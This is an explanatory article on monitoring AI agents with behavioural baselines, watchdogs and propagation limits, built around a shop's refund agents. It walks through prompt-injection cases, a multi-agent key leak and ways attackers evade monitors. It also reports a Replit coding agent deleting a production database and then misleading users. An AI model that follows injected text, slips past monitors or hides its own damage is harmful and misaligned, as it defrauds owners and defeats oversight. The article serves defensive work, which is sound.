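# Behavioural baselines, watchdogs and limits on propagation for AI agents

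## What are behavioural baselines, watchdogs and limits on propagation?

Behavioural baselines, watchdogs and limits on propagation are three defences for systems in which AI agents act with little human supervision. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a database, an email account or a payment service. A behavioural baseline is a model of what an agent normally does. A watchdog is a separate process that checks the agent's activity, often against that baseline, and can raise an alarm or intervene. Limits on propagation restrict the routes by which one agent's output can become another agent's instruction or give that agent new access. Security teams have taken up these defences because an agent can do serious harm using only the access its owners gave it.

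### A support agent and a refund agent

An online shop might use two agents. The support agent reads customers' tickets, queries a stock database and writes replies, but it cannot move money. When the shop owes a customer a refund, the support agent sends a request to the refund agent, which can issue payments.

A tool call is a single request from an agent to a program, such as looking up one item in the stock database or sending one reply. A trace is the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results in one session. On an ordinary morning, the support agent's trace is short. The agent reads a ticket about a broken kettle, queries the database for a replacement, finds none in stock, asks the refund agent to pay £30 and writes to the customer.

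Agents that exchange messages, share storage or hand tasks to one another form a multi-agent system. Delegation is handing over a task with some authority to carry it out. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) builds on work by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance for software. In the paper's terms, a planner, or orchestrator, breaks a goal into subtasks and often delegates them, and an executor carries out particular actions in the plan. The support agent is a planner when it decides that a refund is due, but it also acts as an executor when it queries the database.

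Now suppose that one ticket contains a complaint and also a passage written to steer the agent. The model receives both the shop's instructions and the customer's words as text, so it can follow the customer's words as if they were the shop's instructions. When text in an agent's input makes it follow someone else's instructions, this is called prompt injection. The support agent then requests refunds on forty orders that nobody has complained about.

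### Why permissions do not suffice

Permissions determine which agent may use which tool, and in the hijacked session every permission check passes. The support agent's credentials are genuine, and it is allowed to read tickets and request refunds. The refund agent correctly confirms that the forty requests came from the support agent and pays them.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide presentation by a co-lead of OWASP's list of agent risks, gives a hypothetical example of the same pattern. An agent has a tool that accepts requests in plain language, such as a request to clear out old items. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them, and the agent then sends the affected data outside through email tools it has permission to use. The presentation also covers a real exploit, EchoLeak, in which text hidden in an email led Microsoft's Copilot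 assistant to leak data using the victim's permissions. Sotiropoulos concludes that "zero trust", the practice of verifying every request wherever it comes from, still matters but is not enough alone.

The shop could tighten the agent's permissions, which sometimes works very well. Velida, in *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, describes a personal health-data assistant with twelve tools that only read data, so whatever goes wrong, it has no tool for deleting a record or running code. The shop cannot go that far because its agent has to pay refunds, but it can and should cap the amount. Even then, any permission broad enough for legitimate work is also open to whoever hijacks the agent, and access rules don't take into account the reason for a request. To tell the kettle refund from the forty others, the shop needs to know what its support agent usually does.

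### What each defence contributes

A behavioural baseline supplies that knowledge. The shop can learn the baseline from past traces or declare it in advance. Suppose three months of traces show one to four stock queries per ticket, a refund request on about one ticket in ten, and never a refund for an order the ticket does not mention. An anomaly is activity that departs from the baseline by more than a set amount. It may be harmless, because refund requests could triple in a day after a product recall with no attacker involved.

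The watchdog compares the agent's behaviour with the baseline and acts when they differ. In the shop, it reads the support agent's trace during the session, finds a refund request for an order that isn't in the ticket, holds the request and alerts a member of staff. It has to run separately from the agent, because a check inside the agent's own instructions is exposed to the same injected text. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* points out that individually legitimate actions can combine into a harmful outcome, so the watchdog also has to check whether the series of actions still fits the agent's purpose.

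Baselines and watchdogs can both fail. An attacker might keep the false refunds few and ordinary enough to fall within the baseline, or the watchdog might raise its alarm too late. Limits on propagation bound the harm in those cases without detecting anything. A propagation path is any route by which one agent's output can become another agent's instruction or give it new access. The shop could let the refund agent accept an order number and an amount but no free text, which leaves very little room for injected instructions to hijack that agent too. It could also cap total refunds per hour, so that an unnoticed hijack costs at most that amount for each hour it lasts.

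Access rights, as well as instructions, can spread along these paths. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a coding assistant that holds a powerful access token for a company's software repositories. During a handoff, the token leaks to an agent with fewer privileges. An attacker who can reach only that weaker agent then uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public.

Path limits are the crudest of the three defences, since they slow honest work along with dishonest work. An hourly ceiling on refunds that limits theft also delays real refunds on the day of the recall. The better a shop's watchdog is, the higher it can set the ceiling.

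Three rates describe how good a detector is. Suppose the shop's watchdog checks 1,000 traces, of which 10 are harmful. It flags 8 of the harmful traces and 20 of the harmless ones.

- The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 20 of 990, or about 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: 8 of 28, or about 29%, a figure that sinks further as harmful cases become rarer.

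### From user profiles to agent profiles

The method is decades older than AI agents. In 1987 Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection that did not depend on any particular platform, vulnerability or type of intrusion. Such a system keeps a historical profile of each user. Each action creates a log entry, called an audit record, which the system matches with the right profile. It then updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. It also has a set of rules for detecting misuse. Many later systems used statistics to measure how anomalous an action was, for instance by comparing the commands in a session with those the user normally typed.

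Profiling is well suited to detecting the use of a stolen password, because the thief has all of the user's permissions but doesn't share their habits. An attacker who has hijacked the support agent is in a similar position. Companies now buy profiling products under the name user and entity behaviour analytics, where "entities" are devices, servers and accounts used by software. These products learn which systems each user opens, when they log in and how much data they move, and significant deviations can trigger an investigation.

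The method has only recently been applied to agents. In the TechRadar opinion piece, a field chief information security officer at the security vendor Exabeam argues that most organisations know little about what counts as normal for an autonomous identity. The piece cites the research firm Gartner, whose 2026 review of the field treats agent security as an emerging discipline. A vendor has an interest in describing such a gap, but the differences the article lists between employees and agents are easy to check against the shop.

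An agent's behaviour is most usefully compared with that particular agent's past, or with what its owners built it to do, and hardly at all with human habits. A clerk who logs in at three in the morning deserves a second look, but a support agent normally answers tickets all night. An agent may also call dozens of services within seconds as part of one normal task, far faster than a person could, so a burst of activity means little by itself. Because an agent chooses its own steps between the user's request and the final action, two identical tickets can produce two different traces. An agent's permissions also tend to grow, so one that began by looking things up may later gain the power to start a business process.

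An agent's past is also a less dependable guide than an employee's, for two reasons. First, many agents run only briefly. A system may start one for a single ticket and shut it down a minute later, so the defender has to pool the traces of all agents in the same role. Second, an agent's behaviour can change overnight, which an employee's rarely does. Velida lists several ways this drift can happen without an attacker: the provider updates the model, which changes how it calls tools, the software framework has a bug, or someone accidentally alters the agent's instructions during a deployment. After an update, a watchdog may flag every trace or, worse, compare traces with a baseline that no longer describes the agent's normal behaviour.

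However, agents leave better records than people do. The support agent's trace is more complete than a user's login history because it can contain the ticket the agent read, each query with its result, and the message it sent to the refund agent.

### What OWASP recommends

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* is the most widely reviewed list of agent risks to date. OWASP (2025) released it on 9 December 2025 with input from more than 100 experts. Three of the ten risks concern how harm spreads between agents or how an agent behaves after something has gone wrong: insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07), cascading failures (ASI08) and rogue agents (ASI10).

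Insecure inter-agent communication means that agents exchange messages without encryption, without proof of who sent them, or without any check that the content makes sense. Sotiropoulos describes an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copied description. The other agents then accept it as a peer and send it privileged instructions. He recommends message signing, which shows who wrote a message and that nobody has altered it, and mutual authentication, in which each side proves its identity to the other. In the shop, these measures would keep a stranger from posing as the support agent, but they would not stop the forty refunds, because a hijacked support agent signs its requests with the genuine key. Only a check on content, such as whether the order number in the request also appears in a ticket, addresses that case.

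A cascading failure starts with one fault, with or without an attacker, and grows as other agents act on it. In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, and the defence agents downstream trust the alert and shut down services that were under no threat. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, lists the visible symptoms: rapid propagation, spread from one customer's systems to another's, and feedback loops that repeatedly trigger the same unsafe action. Sotiropoulos advises setting rate limits and dividing agents into separate segments. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, a page by a vendor that sells such controls, also recommends giving agents credentials only when a task needs them, and placing circuit breakers between planner and executor to cut the connection when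 something goes wrong. For the shop, a circuit breaker could suspend all refund requests after the tenth in an hour.

The entry on rogue agents covers agents that have departed from their intended behaviour, whatever the cause. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* emphasises how the agent acts once it has begun to diverge, while other entries cover the original intrusion. Snyk's *Rogue agents* explains that such an agent is hard to catch because each of its actions can look reasonable, and rules that validate one action at a time miss the pattern.

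OWASP gives seven guidelines for this risk, several of which Velida quotes word for word. Four apply directly to the defences described here. Operators should keep complete, signed, unalterable logs of agents' actions, tool calls and messages. They should sort agents into trust zones with strict rules for communication between zones. They should have kill switches and credential revocation ready, and quarantine suspicious agents for examination. They should also deploy behavioural detection, such as "watchdog agents to validate peer behavior and outputs", and watch for collusion and excessive or abnormal actions.

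AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises operators to create trust zones by defining tiers (public, internal operational, privileged), documenting the authorised paths between them, separating the tiers at the network level and setting alarms for any configuration change that would open an unauthorised connection. The support agent, which reads text from strangers, would be in a less trusted tier than the refund agent, with one documented path between the two. Such rules cover the paths the operator has thought of, but agents may find others, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

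The evidence behind the three entries is uneven. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario insist that the listed risks are not theoretical. For rogue agents, they cite a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a production database and, by Sotiropoulos's account, then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the loss. They cite no incident for insecure communication or cascading failures. Both are plausible given how such systems work and decades of experience with ordinary distributed software, but in December 2025 the list's leaders had better public examples of single agents going wrong than of harm spreading between them.

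The guidelines Velida quotes also don't define how much activity is excessive. For his health assistant, he proposes an alert when the agent makes more than five tool calls in response to one message. One to three is normal, he writes, and more than ten is "almost certainly rogue". He gives no error rates for these thresholds, and they would be useless for an agent that normally makes fifty calls per task. He also had no automated alerts or watchdog. The application recorded the tool calls, and a person had to notice any problems.

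## How is a baseline of one agent's normal behaviour built?

Velida chose his limit of five tool calls by judgement. A team with past traces can work out such limits from data. It chooses the signals to record, collects traces of clean sessions, fits a model of normal behaviour to them, decides how large a departure counts as an anomaly, and updates the model as the agent changes. The model may be thresholds on counts, a record of which calls follow which, or rules about when each action is appropriate.

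### Choosing the signals

A signal is anything the defender can measure in a session. Useful signals include the tools an agent calls and their order, the arguments it passes to them, the amount of data it reads, the network addresses it contacts, the accounts it uses, and the number of tokens it consumes. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

The best behaviours to track depend on the agent's job. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests tracking outgoing emails and retrievals across different customers for a support agent, code changes and executed commands for a coding agent, and queries and joins between tables for a data-analysis agent. Using one set of thresholds for all three would raise false alarms on some and miss attacks on others. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* adds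 the number of reasoning steps, how often the agent picks each tool and how often it hands a case to a person. Gradual changes tend to appear in these figures before they affect speed or error rates.

The content of a tool call is far more informative than the fact that it happened. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered a tool's inputs, outputs or both. Zavrak scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the tool names, the length of each response and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments scored 0.64. The same type of classifier scored 0.92 when given the text of the arguments and responses, and a simpler method based on decision trees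 reached 0.975.

Even with the text, one classifier caught just 37% of the attacks that changed only a tool's input, compared with 87% of those that changed both input and output. An input change can be as small as swapping one file path for another, which alters very little text. Zavrak's classifiers learned from labelled attacks, which a team building a baseline rarely has, so the scores are better evidence of which signals are useful than of how well a baseline would perform.

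Leaving out the arguments causes false alarms as well as misses. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that looked for an agent recalling something from memory and then sending an email. It flagged 41.2% of harmless sessions across 13 models. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails its team performs the same operations as one that leaks a secret, and only the recipient's address differs.

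Recording arguments raises privacy concerns because they contain customers' names, complaints and addresses. A company that cannot inspect them for this reason may have to rely on the weaker signals.

### Collecting clean traces

AWS advises teams to record two to four weeks of normal operation before they set any threshold. The events in those weeks matter as much as the length of the period, because if the shop records two quiet weeks, its baseline won't include product recalls or the Christmas rush.

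In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues built baselines for ordinary programs, mainly sendmail, which delivers email. Recordings of real mail might not have covered everything sendmail could legitimately do, so they listed the ways in which messages vary, such as length, content, forwarding and bounced delivery, and wrote 112 test messages to cover them. New patterns of behaviour appeared quickly at first and then almost stopped, which suggested that the collection was nearly complete. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji collected traces from both test runs and live use.

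An agent's owner can do the same. The shop, for example, would write test tickets for rare events, add live traces for everyday work, and keep collecting sessions until new ones stop producing new patterns.

The owner also needs some reason to believe the traces are clean. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built their reference only from runs whose success a company could confirm afterwards, for example from the final state of a database. Only 64 of their 660 runs qualified. Confirmed success is a good test for detecting agents that quietly fail at a task, which was their aim. It is a weaker test for hijacking, since a hijacked agent can answer the customer correctly and also send data to someone else. The shop would have to check separately that each refund and email in its training traces had a legitimate reason.

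### Thresholds on counts

The simplest baseline is an average with a measure of spread. Suppose the support agent handles about three tickets in a session and makes 12 tool calls on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far sessions typically fall from the average, is 3 calls. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends a warning at 2 standard deviations and a critical alert at 3. The shop's warning would then come at 12 + 2 × 3 = 18 calls and its critical alert at 12 + 3 × 3 = 21. If an attacker used the agent to scrape the stock database one query at a time and the session reached 60 calls, both alarms would go off long before it ended. That session would be (60 − 12) / 3 = 16 standard deviations above the average.

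AWS also offers fixed multiples as starting values:

- token use at 5 times the session average
- tool calls at 3 times the usual rate
- memory storage that doubles within an hour
- the cost of a workflow with several agents at 2 times its historical average

AWS chose these numbers to stop agents from wasting money, for instance by reasoning in circles, and it gives no detection or false alarm rates for them. Multiples of the average also don't account for how much an agent normally varies. For the shop's agent, three times the average is 36 calls, which is 8 standard deviations above the average, so an attacker's session of 30 calls wouldn't set off the alarm. For an agent with the same average but a standard deviation of 12, 36 calls is only 2 standard deviations above it, and honest sessions would set off the alarm fairly often.

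Commercial products use similar rules. Boomi's *Detecting anomalies* describes a rule that checks the highest and lowest values in each hour and flags any that differ from the 30-day average by more than a set number of standard deviations. CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, draws a band of expected values that follows daily patterns and longer trends. AWS's *Create Anomaly Detection Alarm* explains that a higher threshold widens the band, so it tolerates more change.

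Suppose that a hijacked session has 12 calls, which is average. The injected text has made the agent send one of its usual emails to an outsider instead of to the customer, so the number of emails is also average. No threshold on either number can catch this session.

### Which calls follow which

A baseline can record the order of actions as well as their number. Forrest and colleagues did this with system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. They slid a short window along each normal trace, or recorded sequence of calls, and noted which calls came one place after each call, two places after, and so on. They then did the same with new traces and counted the pairs that had never occurred in the normal ones.

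The method applies to an agent if tool calls replace system calls. For example, if the trace is "read ticket, query stock, query stock, email customer" and the window looks three places ahead, the database records that "query stock" can come one or two places after "read ticket", and "email customer" can come three places after it. It records the pairs that start from the other calls in the same way.

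A trace of L calls has k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs to check if the window looks k places ahead. With k = 3, the 12-call session has 3 × (12 − 2) = 30 pairs. Suppose the email to the outsider has at least three calls on either side. It forms three pairs with the calls before it and three with the calls after it. If the baseline treats an email to an outsider as a distinct kind of call, all six pairs are new, a mismatch of 6 out of 30, or 20%.

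The shop has to record whether each email's recipient is the customer who wrote the ticket. Forrest and colleagues ignored the parameters of system calls, and if the shop likewise ignored the recipient, every email would look the same and the mismatch would be zero. Recording the raw address wouldn't work either, because a support agent writes to new people every day.

The sequence check can also miss an unusually long run of the same action. A normal ticket can involve up to four stock queries in a row, so the database already allows one query to come one, two or three places after another. A run of sixty queries therefore contains no new pair.

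| Check | 60-call scraping session | 12-call session with an email to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls, alarm at 21 | Alarm | No alarm |
| Order of calls, tool names only | No alarm | No alarm |
| Order of calls, with type of recipient | No alarm | Alarm |

Forrest and colleagues found that the method separated normal from abnormal behaviour well in real programs, although sometimes by a narrow margin. Normal sendmail runs produced no mismatches. With windows of 11 calls, traces of successful intrusions had mismatch rates between 1.7% and 5.3%, except for one at 0.3%. A harmless fault that bounced messages between two machines had a rate of 2.3%, within the range of the intrusions. Forrest and colleagues called the results preliminary and did not set an alarm threshold. They also expected the method to miss any attack that did not make a program behave unusually, including an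 intruder using someone else's account.

A program can be expected to make system calls in consistent sequences because its code is mostly static and the calls occur at fixed places in it. An agent has no such fixed path and may handle two identical tickets differently. It will therefore produce more new but harmless sequences than sendmail does, so a plain sequence baseline works best for agents with narrow, repetitive jobs.

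### Rules learned from traces

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the parts of an agent's tool-call order that matter from the parts that don't. Its system, also named TraceAegis, needs only the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls, which a company can record at a gateway without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. One of the test agents sorts patients at a clinic. It fetches a list of accepted symptom keywords, uses another tool to find which departments suit the patient, then collects a checklist from each department.

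TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels. It gives each tool the earliest position at which it appears in any normal trace, then rechecks the traces and adjusts the levels until they are consistent with one another. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent may call the orthopaedics tool and then the psychiatry tool, or the reverse. Each appears third in some trace, so both belong to level 3 and can be called in either order. The keyword tool must still come before the recommendation tool, and both must come before any department tool.

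The system uses the levels to cut traces into execution units, short paths with one tool from each level. The patient's trace becomes two units, "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics" and "keywords, recommendation, psychiatry". The trace of a patient who needs three departments is then another combination of familiar units rather than a new kind of behaviour.

A language model then turns the units into what Liu and colleagues call constrained behaviours, which are rules for when an action is appropriate. One trace might yield the rule that knee pain leads to orthopaedics, and another the rule that arm pain does. The model merges these into one rule, which says that either complaint can lead to orthopaedics, and drops conditions that appear in only a few cases.

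TraceAegis flags a new trace if any of its units has not occurred before. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the conditions hold, allowing for differences in wording such as "chest discomfort" for "chest pain". In the shop, this check could flag a refund that follows a familiar path but has no complaint in its ticket.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces followed an unfamiliar path because of a task outside the agent's purpose or a malicious tool response. The other half followed a familiar path but had the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. Five language models judged the traces, first on their own and then as part of TraceAegis. The table gives their F1 scores,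 which combine precision and the true positive rate and have a maximum of 1.

| Language model | Clinic, alone | Clinic, with TraceAegis | Purchasing, alone | Purchasing, with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-001 | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
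| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

TraceAegis improved every score, mainly by catching more abnormal traces. In several cases precision fell a little. For GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic agent, it fell from 0.975 to 0.927, while the true positive rate rose from 0.777 to 0.970. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better without TraceAegis.

TraceAegis needed a good language model to detect wrong content in the purchasing agent's traces, but not to detect unfamiliar paths. It caught all 150 traces with an unfamiliar path whichever model it used, because that check compares them with stored units. Of the 150 traces with a familiar path but wrong content, it caught 130 with either GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V3, but only 64 with Gemma.

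Liu and colleagues also tested the system with parts switched off. Without the levels, F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.499 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.965 to 0.756 for DeepSeek-V3. The rules had become muddled. For example, one merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one pattern and left out part of the oncology visit. Without the behavioural rules, the scores fell much less, to 0.892 and 0.908.

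In another test, a technology company's own security testers attacked an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 abnormal paths, or 94.3%. Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate for this test.

These are good results for agents that follow a fixed workflow. The clinic agent always begins with the same two tools, and the purchasing agent's tools mirror a company's departments. A general assistant that books travel in the morning and edits a spreadsheet in the afternoon would have far less stable units, and the results give little indication of how well TraceAegis would work on one. The scores also imply that half the test traces were abnormal, so precision would be much lower where attacks are rare.

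### When the baseline is wrong

**A new agent has no history to build a baseline from.** CloudWatch trains on up to two weeks of data and can start with less, but AWS notes that it cannot model one-off events such as Black Friday. Boomi applies its rule to whatever data a new agent has. Thresholds set from so little data are rough guesses. With only twenty sessions, the shop cannot find the level that one normal session in a hundred exceeds. Naagarajan and Streif had the same problem. With 21 trusted runs, they could not tell which of two detection methods was better, but with 64, one was clearly better. Until it has enough traces, the shop can use test tickets to fill some of the gap and rely on fixed limits that it writes itself.

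Standard deviations work well when sessions cluster evenly around the average, but agents often have many short sessions and a few very long ones. Suppose 90% of sessions take 5 calls and 10% take 50. The average is 9.5 calls and the standard deviation is 13.5, so a warning set two standard deviations above the average triggers at 36.5 calls. It gives a false alarm for every legitimate 50-call session and misses a hijacked short session that has grown to 35 calls.

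Naagarajan and Streif set their alarm threshold by ranking the scores of trusted runs rather than by using standard deviations. They place it so that a chosen share of good runs, 10% in their main tests, lies above it. This quantile method works for any shape of distribution and makes the expected false alarms explicit. It still doesn't work well when different jobs are mixed, because a limit that allows the 50-call sessions is far too loose for the 5-call ones, so the shop should give each type of task its own baseline. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, failed runs were longer than successful ones for an airline agent but slightly shorter for a retail agent, so a single rule about length would have worked for only one of them.

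An agent's owner may not know that the model behind it has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers update models, safety policies and servers without changing the address or version that customers use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

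The owner can detect such changes by running the same set of saved requests at regular intervals. *RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure for comparing version t of a system with version t + 1:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome the system chooses for it, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. D is the share of requests for which that choice changes. If the shop replays 200 old tickets and the agent now chooses a different type of outcome for 24 of them, D is 12%. Some of this may be chance, because models do not always give the same answer twice. In tests by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, also covered in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the same version gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. The shop should therefore replay the tickets twice on the old version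 to measure its normal variation. D also does not count changes within an outcome, such as a refund of £300 where the old version would have paid £30.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent when its model version changes, discarding the old baseline, and building and validating a new one before the agent returns to work. This strict approach is sensible for an agent that can move money. A low-risk agent's absence might do more harm than a week of weak monitoring, so the shop could keep it running under tight fixed limits while new traces accumulate.

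**Harmful activity in the training data.** If a baseline is learned from compromised traces, the compromise counts as normal, and even a few bad sessions can distort the baseline. Suppose a hundred clean sessions average 12 calls, with a standard deviation of 3. Adding five scraping sessions of 60 calls each raises the average to about 14 and the standard deviation to nearly 11. The threshold for a critical alarm then rises from 21 calls to 46. The median, or middle value, would hardly change, which is a reason to prefer it to the average.

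AWS lets users exclude chosen periods from training, such as a deployment or a known incident, but this only helps once someone has found the problem. Problems can persist longer in learned rules. In TraceAegis, new traces can add relations between tools but can never cancel existing ones, so if an attack path gets into the normal traces, the only fix is to remove it and rebuild the levels.

An agent's normal behaviour drifts over time, so a fixed baseline will eventually flag every day's work. AWS advises rolling updates to the baseline, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. But these updates can also make harmful behaviour count as normal. AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration*, a reference page for CloudWatch, warns that faster adaptation raises the chance of treating a real, lasting change as normal. Suppose the support agent's calls grow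 by 5% a week. Each week's rise is well within one standard deviation and triggers no alarm, but after 14 weeks the average has gone from 12 to almost 24, which is above the original critical threshold.

The shop can guard against this by keeping an old, reviewed baseline and comparing the rolling one with it every month or so. AWS similarly recommends monitoring each agent's bill to catch gradual growth that the session metrics don't show. It also recommends showing anomalies alongside deployments and other changes. A rise that began on the day of a prompt change probably has an innocent explanation, but someone should still check it.

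### Declared baselines

An agent's owner can write down what the agent should do instead of learning what it normally does. The shop might declare that the support agent may use only four tools, email only the customer who wrote the ticket, and request refunds only for orders the ticket mentions. The OWASP list tends towards this approach, and SC Media reports that the list repeatedly recommends signed manifests and strict allowlists, which name everything an agent may use and exclude the rest.

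Before Forrest and colleagues wrote, other researchers had formally specified which operations a program could perform and with which parameters. Forrest and colleagues preferred to learn from examples because it spared them from deriving a specification from the program's code. Specifying an agent's behaviour takes a different kind of effort, because no code determines what it does, but its owner usually knows what job it is supposed to do.

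A declared baseline works from the first day. Bad traces cannot contaminate it, and it remains valid after a change of model because the agent's job stays the same. Its weakness is that somebody has to foresee what matters, and general rules written for all agents tend to be poor. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested declared rules on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which injected text is meant to divert agents from their tasks. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless sessions (29.3%). In banking tasks they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless sessions, because honest customers and attackers both move money.

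Some of these false alarms come from the test itself. The rules required approval for certain actions, but the recorded sessions contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of those types. A bank that recorded approvals would have fewer false alarms. A rule that tied each payment to the customer's request would probably help even more, but it would have to be written for the particular agent.

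For most agents, it is sensible to use both declared and learned rules. The shop should declare the few things that must never happen, such as an email to an outsider or a refund without an order, and learn what is hard to state in advance, such as how many queries a ticket needs or how refunds vary over a week. Learned rules in the style of TraceAegis are readable, so a manager could review a list of them, strike out the mistakes and approve the rest as declared rules.

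## How is abnormal behaviour recognised in a group of agents?

A baseline for one agent can miss harm that several agents do together, because each agent's part may be ordinary work. To catch such harm, a defender also has to record which agents communicate and what they send each other.

Suppose three agents maintain the shop's website. The deployment agent reads passwords and keys from a secure store when it updates the site. The encoding agent converts files into a text format that fits inside a web page, and the publishing agent posts help pages for customers. Injected text in a bug report makes the deployment agent send the encoding agent the key to the shop's payment account. The encoding agent converts the key, and the publishing agent posts the result on a public page.

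Each agent's activity is normal when compared with its own past behaviour. The deployment agent reads the secure store twenty times a day and often sends files for encoding. Converting one more file is routine for the encoding agent, as is posting one more page for the publishing agent. A filter that searches new pages for passwords finds nothing because the key has been encoded. The only unusual feature is the route, because nothing from the secure store had ever reached the public website before.

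### The interaction graph

An interaction graph is a map of a system with agents and tools as nodes and messages or tool calls as edges. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, build two such graphs. A static graph, drawn from the system's design, contains every interaction the design allows. A dynamic graph contains the interactions that take place in a particular run, with their times and content. If the arrows follow the data, the leak looks like this:

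secure store → deployment agent → encoding agent → publishing agent → public website

An anomaly at a node is unusual behaviour by a single agent or tool, such as the encoding agent suddenly using an email tool. An anomaly at an edge is unusual communication between two nodes. For example, the deployment agent might write directly to the publishing agent, which it has no reason to contact, or it might use a permitted link to send an instruction where it normally sends a file. He and colleagues assess nodes and edges separately because a harmful message can pass between two agents that both appear to be working normally.

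An anomaly on a path appears only when several links are examined together. Every link in the leak is permitted and used daily. The deployment agent sends site images to the encoding agent, which passes illustrations to the publishing agent. Checking each link separately would find no problem, but a rule that nothing from the secure store may reach the public website would catch the leak.

Paths are harder to learn from past traces than links because there are many more of them. Ten agents that can all write to one another have 10 × 9 = 90 possible links but 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible paths through three agents. Even a large set of clean traces will leave out many legitimate paths, so an alarm on every new path would often go off during harmless work. The shop would therefore do better to list a few forbidden paths than to learn all the normal ones. It also has to give each job a number that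 the agents pass along, or it cannot tell that the encoded text on the website began as a key in the store.

### Comparing observed links with intended ones

AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends watching how agents work together over many requests. It suggests five measures for each workflow:

- the rate of messages between agents
- how often the workflow runs
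- how long agents take to respond
- the error rate for each pair of agents
- changes in the map of which agents communicate

A team records these during normal operation, and CloudWatch looks for statistical deviations, as it does for a single agent. A sudden rise in messages between two agents might mean they are stuck in a loop. AWS also advises searching the logs regularly for agents that receive instructions from unexpected sources or try to reach resources outside their scope.

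The team uses the logs to map the links between agents, then compares the map with the documented trust boundaries. If the design permits four links between the shop's agents and the logs show five, the extra link triggers an alert. An operator can also use the list of permitted links to block all others. A permitted link that has gone unused for months is also worth reviewing, since the shop could probably remove it.

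This check takes few resources, is easy to understand, and needs no examples of attacks. It would not have caught the leaked key, which travelled only along permitted links and added one message to each of them. The map contains only what the logs record, so it would not show a link between two agents that leave each other notes in an unmonitored file. AWS gives no detection or false alarm rates for any of these measures.

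### Matching paths to known attacks

He et al. built a monitor, also called SentinelAgent, that checks paths as well as nodes and edges. It takes the system's configuration and a live feed of its traces as input. A language model reads the agents' roles and tools and drafts a catalogue of normal and abnormal behaviour, which security experts then correct and extend. The monitor relies on this catalogue rather than on training data in the usual sense. The catalogue includes a library of attack paths, routes through the graph that match a known kind of attack. He et al. considered treating every unpredicted path as an attack but expected too many false positives.

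While the agents work, existing safety models check each node and edge for signs such as injected instructions. SentinelAgent also compares the path so far with its library. If the path matches, it checks the nodes and edges again with a stricter setting. If it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to a person. It outputs an alert identifying the suspect agent or message and, for multi-step attacks, the origin of the problem.

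The evidence for SentinelAgent consists of two case studies. One is an email assistant with three agents, which classify, summarise and answer messages. The other is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs agents that read files, browse the web and run code. For each system, He and colleagues listed three normal paths and two attack paths in advance. They report that SentinelAgent detected the attacks they staged.

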